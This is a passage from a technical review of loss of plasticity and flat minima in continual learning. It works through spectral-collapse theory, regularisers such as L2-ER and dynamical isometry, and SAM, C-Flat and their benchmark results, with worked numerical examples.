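The new regulariser matched regenerative regularisation on the easier MNIST tasks and had the lowest error on random-label CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet sequence. It was less sensitive to penalty strength than the alternatives. Regularised networks kept more of their Hessian rank. Lewandowski and colleagues measured this rank on the loss without the penalty, so the penalty's curvature did not inflate the measurement.

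They could not say why training removes curved directions in the first place, or how many a network needs.

### The condition for learning a task in time

Prakash and colleagues worked out how much curvature a task needs, using a simplified network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed output weights and fixed gates, meaning that each unit's on/off state for a given input stays as it was at initialisation. The network's outputs are then linear in the remaining weights, so training has an exact solution.

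The derivation starts from the residual *r*, the list of differences between the network's outputs and the targets. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a loss of half the squared error, a gradient step changes the weights by −ηJᵀr. Since the outputs are linear in the weights, they change by *J* times that amount, which gives

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − ηJJᵀrₖ = (I − ηG)rₖ, with G = JJᵀ

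The matrix *G* is the neural tangent kernel of the network on its training data. Each entry measures how much a weight change that raises one output also raises another. For this loss, the Hessian is JᵀJ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as *G*, so the eigenvalues of *G* are curvatures of the loss.

As in the bowl with two weights, each step multiplies the error along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ, so the fraction left after *K* steps is (1 − ηλ)ᴷ. Prakash and colleagues call an eigenvalue fast if this fraction is at most γ, a small number chosen in advance, and slow otherwise. Solving (1 − ηλ)ᴷ ≤ γ for λ gives the threshold:

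λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/K)) / η

With 1,000 steps, a step size of 0.01 and γ = 0.001, a direction counts as fast if its error falls by at least 99.9%. This requires a curvature of at least (1 − 0.001^(1/1000))/0.01, or about 0.69. After 1,000 steps, only 0.004% of the error remains along a direction of curvature 1, compared with 37% at curvature 0.1 and about 90% at curvature 0.01. Removing 99.9% of the error at curvature 0.01 would take about 69,000 steps.

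Error in slow directions stays there because the kernel is fixed. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular and do not change during training, so each component of the error shrinks at its own rate and none can pass into a faster direction. The final error is therefore at least γ times the part of the initial error that lay in slow directions. If success means a loss of at most *v*, the final residual can be no longer than √(2v), so success requires

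γ × (initial error in slow directions) ≤ √(2v)

In these terms, spectral collapse means that so many eigenvalues have fallen below the threshold that a typical new task cannot meet this condition.

How much the condition rules out depends on γ. Suppose the target loss is 0.005, so √(2v) = 0.1. With γ = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.69 and the initial error in directions below it can be as large as 100, so the condition excludes very little. With γ = 0.9, the threshold falls to about 0.0105 and the error in directions below it can be at most 0.11. Eigenvalues just under 0.69 do little harm, but those far below it can make a task unlearnable.

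Whether a network can learn a task depends on where the initial error lies as well as on how many fast directions the network has. A network with few fast directions can still learn a task whose initial error lies within them. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a network may be unable to learn one task but able to learn another easily.

### Why permuted pixels do not flatten the kernel

Prakash and colleagues proved that, for the simplified network in the limit of infinite width, permuting the pixels does not itself produce a worse kernel. This addresses the doubt that, in the benchmark with permuted pixels, each new permutation might be responsible for the worse kernel instead of earlier training.

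In that limit, the kernel entry for two images depends on their dot product and on how often a random hidden unit is active for both. Applying the same permutation to both images leaves their dot product unchanged, because the same products are added in a different order. A unit responds to a permuted image as a unit with correspondingly rearranged weights responds to the original. The initial weights are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, so the rearranged weights are just as likely as the original ones. The expected kernel is therefore the same for every permutation, and a finite network's kernel differs from it only by chance.

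A newly initialized network should therefore learn any permutation as easily as any other, so any decline must come from what earlier training did to the weights. The proof doesn't show which change in the weights causes the decline.

The frozen gates create a difficulty here. They keep the kernel *G* fixed throughout training on a task, and its measured rank stayed fairly flat across tasks while accuracy fell. The rank that fell with accuracy was that of a version weighted by the curvature of the loss:

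G_LW = C^(1/2) G C^(1/2)

where *C* is the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the outputs. This weighted kernel has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation to the Hessian, so it links the simplified analysis to the curvature of ordinary networks.

The matrix *C* depends on the network's predictions but not on the labels. With two classes, its entries are proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the probability given to one class. This product is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99, so a very confident network has little measured curvature, even if its predictions are wrong for the new task. But a confidently wrong network also has a large gradient, which can drive learning without curvature. The cross-entropy version of the theory is a local approximation that includes this effect only as an added term.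 A collapsed weighted kernel is therefore weaker evidence of slow learning than a collapsed kernel under squared error.

### L2-ER and its rivals on four benchmarks

Prakash and colleagues used the link to the Gauss–Newton matrix to design a regulariser, L2-ER. A common approximation splits each layer's block of that matrix into two factors, one built from the layer's input activations and one from the gradients that flow back to it. Under this approximation, the rank of the block is the product of the two factors' ranks. If the gradient factor has rank 10, raising the rank of the activations from 5 to 100 raises the rank of the block from 50 to 1,000. L2-ER therefore rewards activations with a high effective rank, which it calculates from the entropy of their singular values instead of the 99% rule.

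L2-ER also includes an L2 penalty on large weights, which acts like weight decay. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out part of the Hessian, and that part could cancel some of the curvature. A penalty of *q* times the sum of the squared weights guards against this by adding 2*q* to every eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. But this added curvature pulls the weights towards zero and doesn't directly help the network fit the new data.

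The experiments compared L2-ER with other methods on four benchmarks. Permuted MNIST had 800 tasks and Continual ImageNet had 2,000 two-class tasks. Incremental CIFAR started with five classes of CIFAR-100 and added five more at each stage until it reached 100. In Slippery Ant, a simulated four-legged robot had to adjust its gait when the friction of the ground changed every two million steps. The other methods included continual backpropagation, which keeps re-initialising a few little-used units, and spectral regularisation, which keeps the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix (the most the matrix can stretch an input) near a target.

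| Method | Permuted MNIST | Continual ImageNet | Incremental CIFAR | Slippery Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Effective-rank reward alone | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| L2 penalty alone | kept | lost | kept | kept |
| Continual backpropagation | kept | kept | lost | kept |
| Layer normalisation with L2 penalty | lost | kept | kept | kept |
| Spectral regularisation | kept | kept | lost | kept |
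| L2-ER | kept | kept | kept | kept |

On Incremental CIFAR, where tasks get harder, a method counted as keeping plasticity if it beat a network re-initialised at every stage. Training with spectral regularisation took roughly twice as long on this benchmark. On Slippery Ant, continual backpropagation also used an L2 penalty.

The results in the table are averages over five or ten runs, and some are less certain than the table suggests. When Prakash and colleagues plotted Hessian spectra for Continual ImageNet, they grouped the L2 penalty with the methods that preserved plasticity. In one run on that benchmark, even the effective-rank reward alone succeeded. On Permuted MNIST, they fixed the step size at 0.01 to make the loss of plasticity easier to see, because smaller step sizes gave only marginal differences in performance.

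The spectra matched the outcomes well. On Continual ImageNet, ordinary training had a broad spread of eigenvalues at the start of task 100 but had lost it by task 1,400. Successful methods kept a broad spread, including those designed for other purposes, such as continual backpropagation. Even a small loss of accuracy coincided with a difference in the spectrum. On Permuted MNIST, the network trained with an L2 penalty lost about one percentage point of accuracy over training, and its spectrum was slightly narrower than those of L2-ER and continual backpropagation.

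The results are less clear about why L2-ER works. The effective-rank reward, which is meant to widen the spectrum, failed on every benchmark when used alone, as the feature-rank penalty had in 2023. The L2 penalty alone succeeded on three of the four. High-rank activations may help only when something else limits the weights, or the L2 penalty may account for most of the benefit.

### Dynamical isometry and better-conditioned critics

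Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, argue that the evenness of the kernel's eigenvalues matters more than their size. To first order, a small gradient step lowers the loss by η gᵀGg, where η is the step size, *G* is the kernel and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. A future task could produce a gradient in any direction, so a plastic network must be able to make reasonable progress in all of them.

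If the step size is at most 1/λmax, which is safe for the largest eigenvalue, worst-case progress is proportional to λmin/λmax. Multiplying the whole kernel by a constant does not improve worst-case progress, because the safe step size shrinks by the same factor. For example, eigenvalues of 100 and 1 give the same ratio, 0.01, as eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01. The ratio is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal.

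No finite network can have a perfectly even kernel for every dataset, since the kernel's rank cannot exceed the number of weights. Rosseau and colleagues therefore aim for dynamical isometry, in which the singular values of each layer's matrix of derivatives are close to one, so the layer passes on small changes in its input with little stretching or shrinking. If the inputs have no preferred direction, such a network has a nearly even kernel on average.

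Each layer has to satisfy the condition separately, because the kernel is a sum of contributions from all the layers. If one layer doubles a signal along some direction and the next halves it, the network as a whole preserves the signal, but the activations between the two layers are distorted.

They enforce the condition with a penalty on each weight matrix *W*, which for a matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs is

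‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)²

where σᵢ are the singular values of *W*. As they describe spectral regularisation, it pushes only the largest singular value towards one. For a matrix with singular values 1, 1 and 0.01, spectral regularisation has nothing to correct, while the isometry penalty is about 1 because the third direction has nearly vanished.

The penalty can also revive dead ReLU units, because it acts on their weights without needing a gradient from the task. It pushes the weight vectors of different units to be perpendicular, so when the weights of active units change, those of dead units may change too, and the dead units may start responding to inputs again. Revival isn't guaranteed, but in the experiments the penalty reduced or reversed the build-up of inactive units.

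Their optimiser, AdamO, applies the penalty separately from Adam's running averages, so the penalty's gradient does not distort the size of the task updates. They tested it with eight random seeds on 1,000 pixel-permutation tasks, 200 random-label tasks and 1,000 label-shuffling tasks. Their methods beat the alternatives on all three, by smaller margins on label shuffling. In reinforcement learning, they cycled an agent through four miniature Atari games 20 times, at 15 million steps per game. A standard agent gradually lost its ability to learn, while agents trained with AdamO performed consistently. A small transformer also trained stably with AdamO at a step size where standard versions degraded.

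The penalty raises small singular values and lowers large ones, so these results don't show which matter more. The comparison with spectral regularisation hints that the small ones matter, because that method limits only the largest.

Palenicek and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why their reinforcement learning critics were well-conditioned. They showed that, under their assumptions, cross-entropy with enough weight decay puts an upper limit on the condition number of the Hessian, while squared error does not. The guarantee does not strictly cover their final algorithm, XQC, because it uses no weight decay and its Hessian was not always positive definite, meaning that the loss sometimes curved downwards in some directions. XQC combines cross-entropy with batch normalisation and weights of fixed length. It matched or beat strong competitors across 55 control tasks that used body sensors,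 with about 4.5 times fewer parameters than the closest competitor.

Those tests also trained each agent on a single task instead of a sequence of tasks. The critics with layer normalisation stood out for their large outlying eigenvalues, so their visible fault was very steep directions rather than flat ones.

### Testing the curvature count

Most of the evidence for this view is correlational. The Hessian is measured at the start of a task and accuracy at the end, so the collapse precedes the failure, but an earlier change, such as weight growth, could cause both. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that their causal claim is empirical and does not follow from their theory. Removing L2-ER brought back both the collapse and the loss of plasticity. This is stronger evidence, but the removal also lifted a limit on the size of the weights.

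The correlation was weaker on Incremental CIFAR. Over the first ten stages, networks with curvature in more directions tended to be more accurate, but over all 20 the relationship was less clear. Half of the classes are new to the network at the second stage, but only 5% are new at the twentieth, so the Hessian looks like that of a task the network has already solved, which normally has a low rank. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the measure is inaccurate on this benchmark.

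A high Hessian rank does not guarantee learning either. Baveja and colleagues, who include Lewandowski, found that the rank stayed high in a network with L2 weight decay even though its accuracy fell to chance. The rank followed a similar path with the Wasserstein regulariser, but accuracy stayed at about 65%. Hessian rank is therefore not a complete explanation by the standard that the 2023 work applied to weight growth and feature rank. Baveja and colleagues attribute the failure to steps that were too large for the noise in the gradients, which can happen even when the rank is high.

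Strictly, the theory also applies only to linearised networks trained with plain gradient descent. In a real network the kernel changes as the features change, so a direction that starts slow may later become fast. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so a threshold on the Hessian's eigenvalues does not apply to it directly. Both Lewandowski and colleagues and Baveja and colleagues used Adam in their experiments.

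### How far the two views conflict

The theory assumes that the step size times the largest eigenvalue is at most 1, half the value at which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss. This assumption rules out the failure that the smoothness view describes, in which steps are too long for the most sharply curved direction.

A steep direction can slow learning in the others by forcing a smaller step size. With ten directions of curvature 1, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, all ten lie above the threshold of 0.69 and lose nearly all their error. If the curvature of one direction rises to 1,000, training at that step size would diverge. Cutting the step size to 0.001 restores stability but raises the threshold to 6.9, and the other nine directions now keep 37% of their error, although their own curvature has not changed. The effective rank under the 99% rule falls from 10 to 1, because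 the steep direction makes up 99.1% of the total curvature. A single steepening direction can therefore both raise sharpness and reduce the number of usable directions.

Baveja and colleagues note that the two usually occur together in modern networks, as curvature concentrates in a few outlying eigenvalues. They argue that this concentration also makes the largest eigenvalue more sensitive to changes in the data and weights, so a step size that was safe may become unsafe.

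The views make different predictions about the step size. If too many directions are slow and training is already stable, a shorter step makes the problem worse, because halving the step size doubles the threshold below which a direction is slow. If steps are too long for the steepest directions, a shorter step helps. The schedule of Baveja and colleagues shortened the steps in the network with L2 weight decay and moderately lengthened them in networks that used CReLU, which passes on the positive and negative parts of each input separately. Both kinds of network improved. The schedule also kept the Hessian rank higher than ordinary training did, particularly with L2 weight decay, so overly long steps may be one cause of the collapse.

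Sharpness can also rise without any loss of usable directions. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a rise for agents that choose actions by adding random noise to a preferred action. As the agent becomes more certain and the noise σ shrinks, the sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, grows in proportion to 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 would multiply it by 25. The leading term of the Hessian grows by that factor in every direction, so its relative curvatures do not change, and a step size 25 times smaller restores the original rate of progress in each direction.

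The same arithmetic applies to a method that flattens the loss. If it lowers only the steepest directions, it allows longer steps, which bring more of the other directions above the threshold. If it divides every curvature by 100 and the step size stays the same, a direction's curvature falls from 1 to 0.01, and it keeps 90% of its error instead of almost none. The two views clearly disagree about whether flattening helps only in this second case, and they no longer disagree if the step size can safely grow a hundredfold.

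## The view that flat minima protect old knowledge, not the capacity to learn

The dispute over steep and flat directions is about how fast a network can lower its loss on new data. Most researchers who brought flat minima into continual learning wanted instead to keep the network from forgetting. Their central argument, a short calculation about the old task's loss, gives a reason to expect less forgetting at a flat minimum, but no reason to expect faster learning of the next task.

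### What a move costs the old task

Suppose training on an old task ends at a minimum w₁, and training on a new task then moves the weights by Δ. The gradient of the old loss is zero at w₁, so for a small move the old loss rises by about ½ ΔᵀHΔ, where H is its Hessian there. To see how large this can get, split Δ into components along the Hessian's eigenvectors. If the component along the direction of curvature λᵢ has length cᵢ, then

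½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ² ≤ ½ λmax ‖Δ‖²

because no curvature exceeds λmax, the sharpness, and the squared lengths add up to ‖Δ‖². Forgetting is therefore at most about half the sharpness times the squared distance that the weights travel. The bound comes from Mirzadeh and colleagues' *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020).

At a sharpness of 200, a move of length 0.1 can raise the old loss by ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1.0. At a sharpness of 20, the same move raises it by at most 0.1. The increase grows with the square of the distance but only linearly with sharpness, so a move of about 0.32 in the flatter network can again raise the old loss by 1.0.

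The bound can be very loose, since the old task's loss rises by the full bound only if the whole move lies along the steepest direction. Suppose a network has a million weights and its old Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 200 and zeros elsewhere. A move of length 0.1 in a random direction raises the old loss by about 0.0001 on average, ten thousand times less than the bound allows. Training on a new task doesn't move the weights at random, and it may well use the directions that the old task depends on, so the real increase lies somewhere in between. The calculation also fails if the weights move far enough for the curvature to change.

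The derivation of the bound does not use the new task's loss. For example, a network with a single weight x might start at x = 0, the minimum of an old loss ½hx² with curvature h, and then train on the new loss ½(x − 1)². Ten gradient steps of size 0.1 bring x to 0.65 and cut the new loss from 0.5 to 0.06, whatever the value of h. The old loss rises to 4.2 if h is 20 and to 42 if h is 200, so the network with the sharper minimum forgets ten times as much but learns the new task equally well. In a real network the same weights shape both losses, so their curvatures may be related, but the bound does not show that they are.

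### From training regimes to SAM

Mirzadeh and colleagues used the bound to explain why common training settings affect forgetting. They varied the learning rate, its decay, the batch size and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The right settings make the gradients noisier, which steers training towards wide minima. Keskar and colleagues had proposed the same mechanism to explain why networks trained with small batches generalise better.

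Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, found that networks pre-trained on a large general dataset forget less than networks that start from random weights. They compared the two on sequences of text and image tasks and kept the other settings the same. For the image networks, they removed 267 classes from the pre-training data to avoid overlap with the later tasks. After a sequence of five different image datasets, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by 38.3 points in the pre-trained network and 51.5 points in the network that started from random weights. On the text tasks, both networks reached similar accuracy on each task just after learning it, so pre-training mainly reduced forgetting.

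Since the bound contains both sharpness and distance, either could explain the difference. Mehta and colleagues plotted the first task's loss around the weights reached after each later task. On the image sequence, the pre-trained and randomly initialised networks had drifted about the same distance, but the first task's loss had risen much more in the randomly initialised one. Average sharpness, measured with Keskar and colleagues' box search, was 0.1 with pre-training and 2.1 without it. On five text datasets the gap was proportionally much smaller, 28.3 against 32.7, but pre-training still reduced forgetting, so flatness may not explain all of the benefit.

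They then trained on each task with SAM, which reduced forgetting further and beat several specialised continual-learning methods. In some settings, it did so without a store of old examples that grows with the number of tasks.

### What C-Flat adds to SAM's objective

Bian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Make Continual Learning Stronger via C-Flat*, argued that SAM can settle in a sharp minimum if its loss is low enough. Their method, C-Flat, combines two measures of flatness over all moves ε no longer than ρ:

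R⁰(w) = max [ L(w + ε) − L(w) ]

R¹(w) = ρ × max ‖∇L(w + ε)‖

Zeroth-order sharpness, R⁰, is the largest rise in the loss L within a given radius of the current weights. First-order flatness, R¹, is the steepest slope within that radius, multiplied by the radius. They are called zeroth-order and first-order because R⁰ uses the loss itself and R¹ uses its first derivative. SAM minimises L + R⁰, which equals the highest loss within the radius. C-Flat minimises L + R⁰ + λR¹, where λ sets the weight of R¹.

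At the bottom of a bowl with sharpness h, R⁰ is ½hρ² and R¹ is hρ², so both measures rank bowls in the same order. The extra term matters when a sharper minimum has a lower loss. With ρ = 0.05, compare a minimum A with loss 0 and sharpness 200 to a minimum B with loss 0.24 and sharpness 20:

| | Loss | R⁰ | R¹ | SAM's objective | C-Flat's objective (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
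| B | 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.265 | 0.275 |

SAM favours A and C-Flat favours B. The forgetting bound is ten times lower for B than for A, given the same later change in the weights. But B has a higher loss on the current task, so C-Flat's extra term can worsen learning on that task in exchange for less forgetting later.

Exact second derivatives would take too much computation, so C-Flat estimates the slope of R¹ from extra gradients. Each update needs four gradients, twice as many as SAM.

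### Benchmark gains

Bian and colleagues tested C-Flat on class-incremental image benchmarks. The network learns groups of classes in sequence, and at test time it must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which group an image comes from. C-Flat replaced the optimiser in seven existing methods. Some replay stored examples of old classes, some penalise changes to what the network has learned, and some add new modules for new classes.

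The tests covered six ways of splitting CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and Tiny-ImageNet into tasks. The score was average accuracy, meaning accuracy on all classes seen so far, averaged over the stages of training. C-Flat raised it in 39 of 42 comparisons and lowered it in two. The mean gain on each benchmark was between 0.6 and 1.3 points, and the largest single gain was 3.0. C-Flat also flattened the loss landscape, as intended. For one method on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, sharpness after 150 epochs was 6.25 with C-Flat and 21.07 without it. By the bound, the same change in weights would raise the loss on old tasks about a third as much.

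In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, split into five tasks with replay, C-Flat scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary training and 1.9 points higher than SAM, which suggests that the extra term matters. *Beyond Sharpness* later compared SAM and C-Flat inside six methods on four task splits, using essentially the same score. But SAM scored higher in 14 of those 24 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

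*Beyond Sharpness* also introduced FLAD, which changes the direction in which SAM looks for the worst nearby loss. SAM steps uphill along the batch gradient, which combines a part shared with the whole dataset and batch-specific noise. FLAD estimates the shared part with a running average of recent gradients, subtracts a fixed multiple of it and steps along what remains. It does the same for the first-order term. In ordinary image classification, stepping along the noise alone gave the best accuracy, while stepping along the full-dataset gradient made results worse. One interpretation is that penalising the shared direction works against the progress training needs to make.

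FLAD had the highest average accuracy in all 24 comparisons, but its gains were often small relative to the variation between runs. With replay on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, for example, ordinary training scored 49.9%, SAM and C-Flat about 51.2% each, and FLAD 51.8%, with a standard deviation of about one point over three runs.

*C-Flat++* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation by using C-Flat only when the squared gradient is large relative to an expected curve, which happened on 24% to 31% of steps. In one speed test, C-Flat++ processed about 1,770 images per second, compared with 940 for C-Flat and 2,720 for ordinary training. Across eight benchmarks, the mean gain over seven methods ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 points for C-Flat and from 0.7 to 1.4 for C-Flat++. Some combinations did worse. On one benchmark, C-Flat lowered the accuracy of FOSTER, a method that adds modules,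 from 31.8% to 29.3%.

The timing of the flattening also mattered. When Li and colleagues used C-Flat for only a quarter of the steps, final accuracy was 58.6% if those steps came last and 57.6% if they came first, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. The forgetting bound would predict this, since it depends only on the curvature where training on a task ends.

*A Faster Path to Continual Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-Flat Turbo, a variant of C-Flat that computes a slowly changing part of the flatness gradient once and reuses it for several steps. On pre-trained image networks, Turbo ran at 59% to 68% of the speed of ordinary training, while C-Flat ran at about 26% to 34%. Turbo was also usually slightly more accurate than C-Flat.

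These pre-trained networks gained little from SAM. Under one continual-learning method, average accuracy was 87.9% with ordinary training and 88.2% with SAM, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Turbo reached 89.6%. *A Faster Path to Continual Learning* attributes SAM's small effect to the pre-trained weights, which already lie in a region of uniformly low loss. This explanation fits the earlier finding that pre-training produces flatter minima, and it suggests that flattening helps most when a network starts from random weights.

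### Learning and remembering in one score

Average accuracy combines how well a network learned each task with how much of it the network kept. Mehta and colleagues report the two separately. Let S(t, τ) be the accuracy on task τ after training on task t. Learning accuracy is the average of S(τ, τ), the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it. If F is the average drop on earlier tasks since then, the final average accuracy after T tasks is

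final accuracy = learning accuracy − F × (T − 1)/T

With five tasks, a network with a learning accuracy of 80% and an average drop of 25 points on the first four tasks finishes with an average accuracy of 60%. A network with a learning accuracy of 70% and an average drop of 12.5 points also finishes at 60%, although it learns less well and remembers more.

The two C-Flat studies give part of this breakdown for some methods. They report accuracy on the newest task just after the network learned it, and accuracy on the older tasks at the same moment. The first three rows below come from Bian and colleagues, who split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes. The other rows come from Li and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-100.

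| Method | Old tasks, ordinary (%) | Old tasks, C-Flat (%) | Newest task, ordinary (%) | Newest task, C-Flat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 36.36 | 37.12 | 80.25 | 82.20 |
| PODNet | 46.32 | 47.44 | 62.65 | 64.75 |
| FOSTER | 58.50 | 61.35 | 62.05 | 63.05 |
| Replay | 35.96 | 36.87 | 83.50 | 85.50 |
| WA | 51.49 | 51.34 | 56.60 | 69.40 |
| MEMO | 56.63 | 59.36 | 65.40 | 68.80 |

C-Flat improved accuracy on the newest task with all six methods, and with five of them it improved accuracy more on the newest task than on old tasks. With WA, accuracy rose 12.8 points on the newest task and fell 0.15 points on old tasks. If flat minima only protected old knowledge, accuracy on the newest task should not have improved.

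This pattern is hard to see in the final score because the newest task is only a small part of that score. For iCaRL, the newest task has five of the 100 classes, so its gain of 1.95 points adds only about 0.1 points to the overall accuracy. The smaller gain on the other 95 classes adds about 0.7 points.

A network can also be more accurate on old tasks despite forgetting more. Li and colleagues found that C-Flat appeared to forget more than ordinary training in four of seven cases. They explain this with an example in which ordinary training reaches 80% on the first task and falls to 70% after the second, while C-Flat++ reaches 90% and falls to 75%. In that example, C-Flat++ loses 15 points instead of 10 and finishes ahead only because it learned the first task better.

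Even so, the gains on the newest task are weak evidence that flat minima preserve plasticity. The network was trained with C-Flat on every task, including the newest, so the gains could come from using a better optimiser on that task rather than from starting at a flat minimum. SAM also raises accuracy on unseen images in ordinary single-task training, and the table shows accuracy on unseen images, not how well the network fits its training data. Training with C-Flat on the old tasks and an ordinary optimiser on the newest one would separate these effects.

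Accuracy on new classes also depends on how often the network predicts them instead of old ones. Replay scores 83.5% on the newest task and 36% on the old ones, which suggests it strongly favours recent classes. WA rescales the output layer to correct this bias, and its two scores are much closer. A method can therefore improve accuracy on new classes while lowering it on old ones. This trade-off cannot fully explain C-Flat's gains, because accuracy on old tasks usually rose too.

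These benchmarks are also short, with at most a few dozen tasks, while Prakash and colleagues observed spectral collapse in sequences of hundreds or thousands. None of the scores in the table is compared with that of a freshly initialised network, so they do not show whether plasticity had declined.

### How a flat minimum can leave more room to learn

Supporters of flat minima can answer that protecting old knowledge and learning new data are linked in practice. Many continual-learning methods limit forgetting by restricting changes to the weights. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Gradient projection removes the part of each update that lies along directions the old tasks rely on. Both limit how far the network can move towards a solution for the new task. If the old minimum is flat, the weights can move further for the same increase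 in loss on the old tasks, so the method can restrict them less.

Under the forgetting bound, the weights can move a distance of √(2 × 0.1/λmax) without raising the old loss by more than 0.1. This distance is 0.032 when the sharpness λmax is 200 and 0.1 when it is 20, so a tenfold reduction in sharpness lets the weights move about three times as far.

Replay works in a similar way, because it trains on the old and new losses together. Return to the network with one weight, but let the new loss be 10(x − 1)², which is 10 at the start. If the network minimises the sum of this and the old loss ½hx², it settles at x = 20/(20 + h):

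| Old sharpness h | Final x | Old loss | New loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The same restraint holds back the network with the flatter old loss less, so that network learns far more of the new task and forgets more of the old one. Whether a flat minimum improves memory or learning thus depends on how strongly the method restrains the weights. This could be why C-Flat sometimes improved performance on the newest task but increased forgetting, although the C-Flat studies did not test this.

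The clearest attempt to use this room is a family of gradient-projection methods that includes FS-DGPM. Standard projection completely blocks updates along protected directions. FS-DGPM gives each protected direction an adjustable weight, which it can lower to let part of the update through. It also flattens the loss similarly to SAM. When Bian and colleagues used C-Flat in five variants of this approach, accuracy rose by 0.35 to 0.79 points from about 73%. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much of the gain came from learning the new tasks better.

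Because the definition of plasticity includes the training procedure, a restrained network becomes more plastic when its weights can move further. But this gain exists only where something restrains the weights. In the shuffled-label experiments of Lewandowski and colleagues, the training loss contained no old labels and no penalty for forgetting them. The weights could move any distance from the old minimum, and the networks still lost plasticity.

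## Which loss is flat, and by which measure

When one task ends and the next begins, the same weights lie on the loss landscapes of the old task, the new task, and any probe task a researcher chooses. The three views are based on measurements of different landscapes, so some of their results only appear to conflict.

| View | Loss | When | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat minima protect old knowledge | The old task's | End of training on the old task | Largest eigenvalue, or highest loss nearby |
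| Too few directions curve | The new task's | Before the first step on the new task | Effective rank |
| A smooth landscape preserves plasticity | A random probe task's | Checkpoints during training | Largest eigenvalue, and conflict between gradients |

SAM belongs with the first row, because it flattens the loss of the current task and has no access to the next one.

### What the three losses share

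Prakash and colleagues use a standard formula that splits the Hessian into two parts:

H = JᵀCJ + Σₒ (∂ℓ/∂zₒ) ∇²zₒ

J and C are the derivative matrices from their theory of spectral collapse, and the zₒ are the network's outputs. The first part is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which does not depend on the labels if the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. The second part depends on the labels through the size of the errors.

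If the new task only relabels the same images, the first part is the same for the old and new losses at the moment of the switch. The second part is close to zero for the old loss, which the network has fitted, but may be large for the new one. In the 2023 probe of Lyle and colleagues, the random shifts average to zero, so the second part also averages to zero and the probe's Hessian is on average proportional to JᵀJ.

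A change in the target can make the loss sharper even if no weight moves. For example, a small network has one ReLU unit, an input fixed at 1, a weight *a* into the unit and a weight *b* out of it. As long as *a* is positive, the output is *ab*, and the loss for a target *y* is ½(ab − y)². With a = b = 1 and a target of 1, the error is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. If the target changes to −1, the error of 2 adds a term to the Hessian, and the eigenvalues become 4 and −2. The sharpness, measured by the largest eigenvalue, has doubled, and the loss now curves downwards in one direction.

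On shuffled-label benchmarks, a flat old minimum and low curvature at the start of the new task may therefore be largely the same thing. With cross-entropy, confident predictions shrink C, which flattens the old minimum and removes curvature from the new loss. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) found an example of such flattening in a network trained on MNIST, whose sharpness could fall from epoch to epoch while its training error and the function it had learned stayed the same.

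The old Hessian resembles the new one less when the inputs change, as they do with permuted pixels or new classes of photograph. The derivatives J then change too, and the two Hessians may not resemble each other in either part.

### One function, two sharpnesses

Sharpness also depends on the relative scale of the weights in different layers. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that this rescaling can make any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily sharp.

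In the one-unit network, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. When the network has no error, the Hessian's eigenvalues for weights (a, b) are a² + b² and 0, so the sharpness is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The two networks make the same predictions on unseen data, so this difference in sharpness cannot affect generalisation.

Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. If flatness is the volume of the region where the loss stays low, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description suggests, every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat, because the region extends without limit along the curve ab = 1. The worst loss nearby, which Keskar and colleagues measured and SAM minimises, changes with rescaling much as sharpness does. Moving a distance of 0.1 from (10, 0.1) can set *b* to zero and raise the loss by 0.5, while moving the same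 distance from (1, 1) raises it by at most about 0.01. SAM's objective would therefore be lower at (1, 1), although the two networks behave identically.

Plasticity is another matter, because it depends on what the optimiser does next. Suppose the target moves from 1 to 1.1, and let *e* be the error, ab − 1.1. One gradient step of size η changes *a* by −ηeb and *b* by −ηea. Multiplying out the new weights and dropping a tiny term in e² gives

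e′ ≈ e × (1 − η(a² + b²))

so the sharpness directly sets the speed at which the network corrects itself:

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2 | 100.01 |
| Error left after one step of size 0.01 | 98% | about 0.01% |
| Error left after one step of size 0.03 | 94% | 200%, with the opposite sign |
| Step size above which the error grows | 1 | 0.02 |

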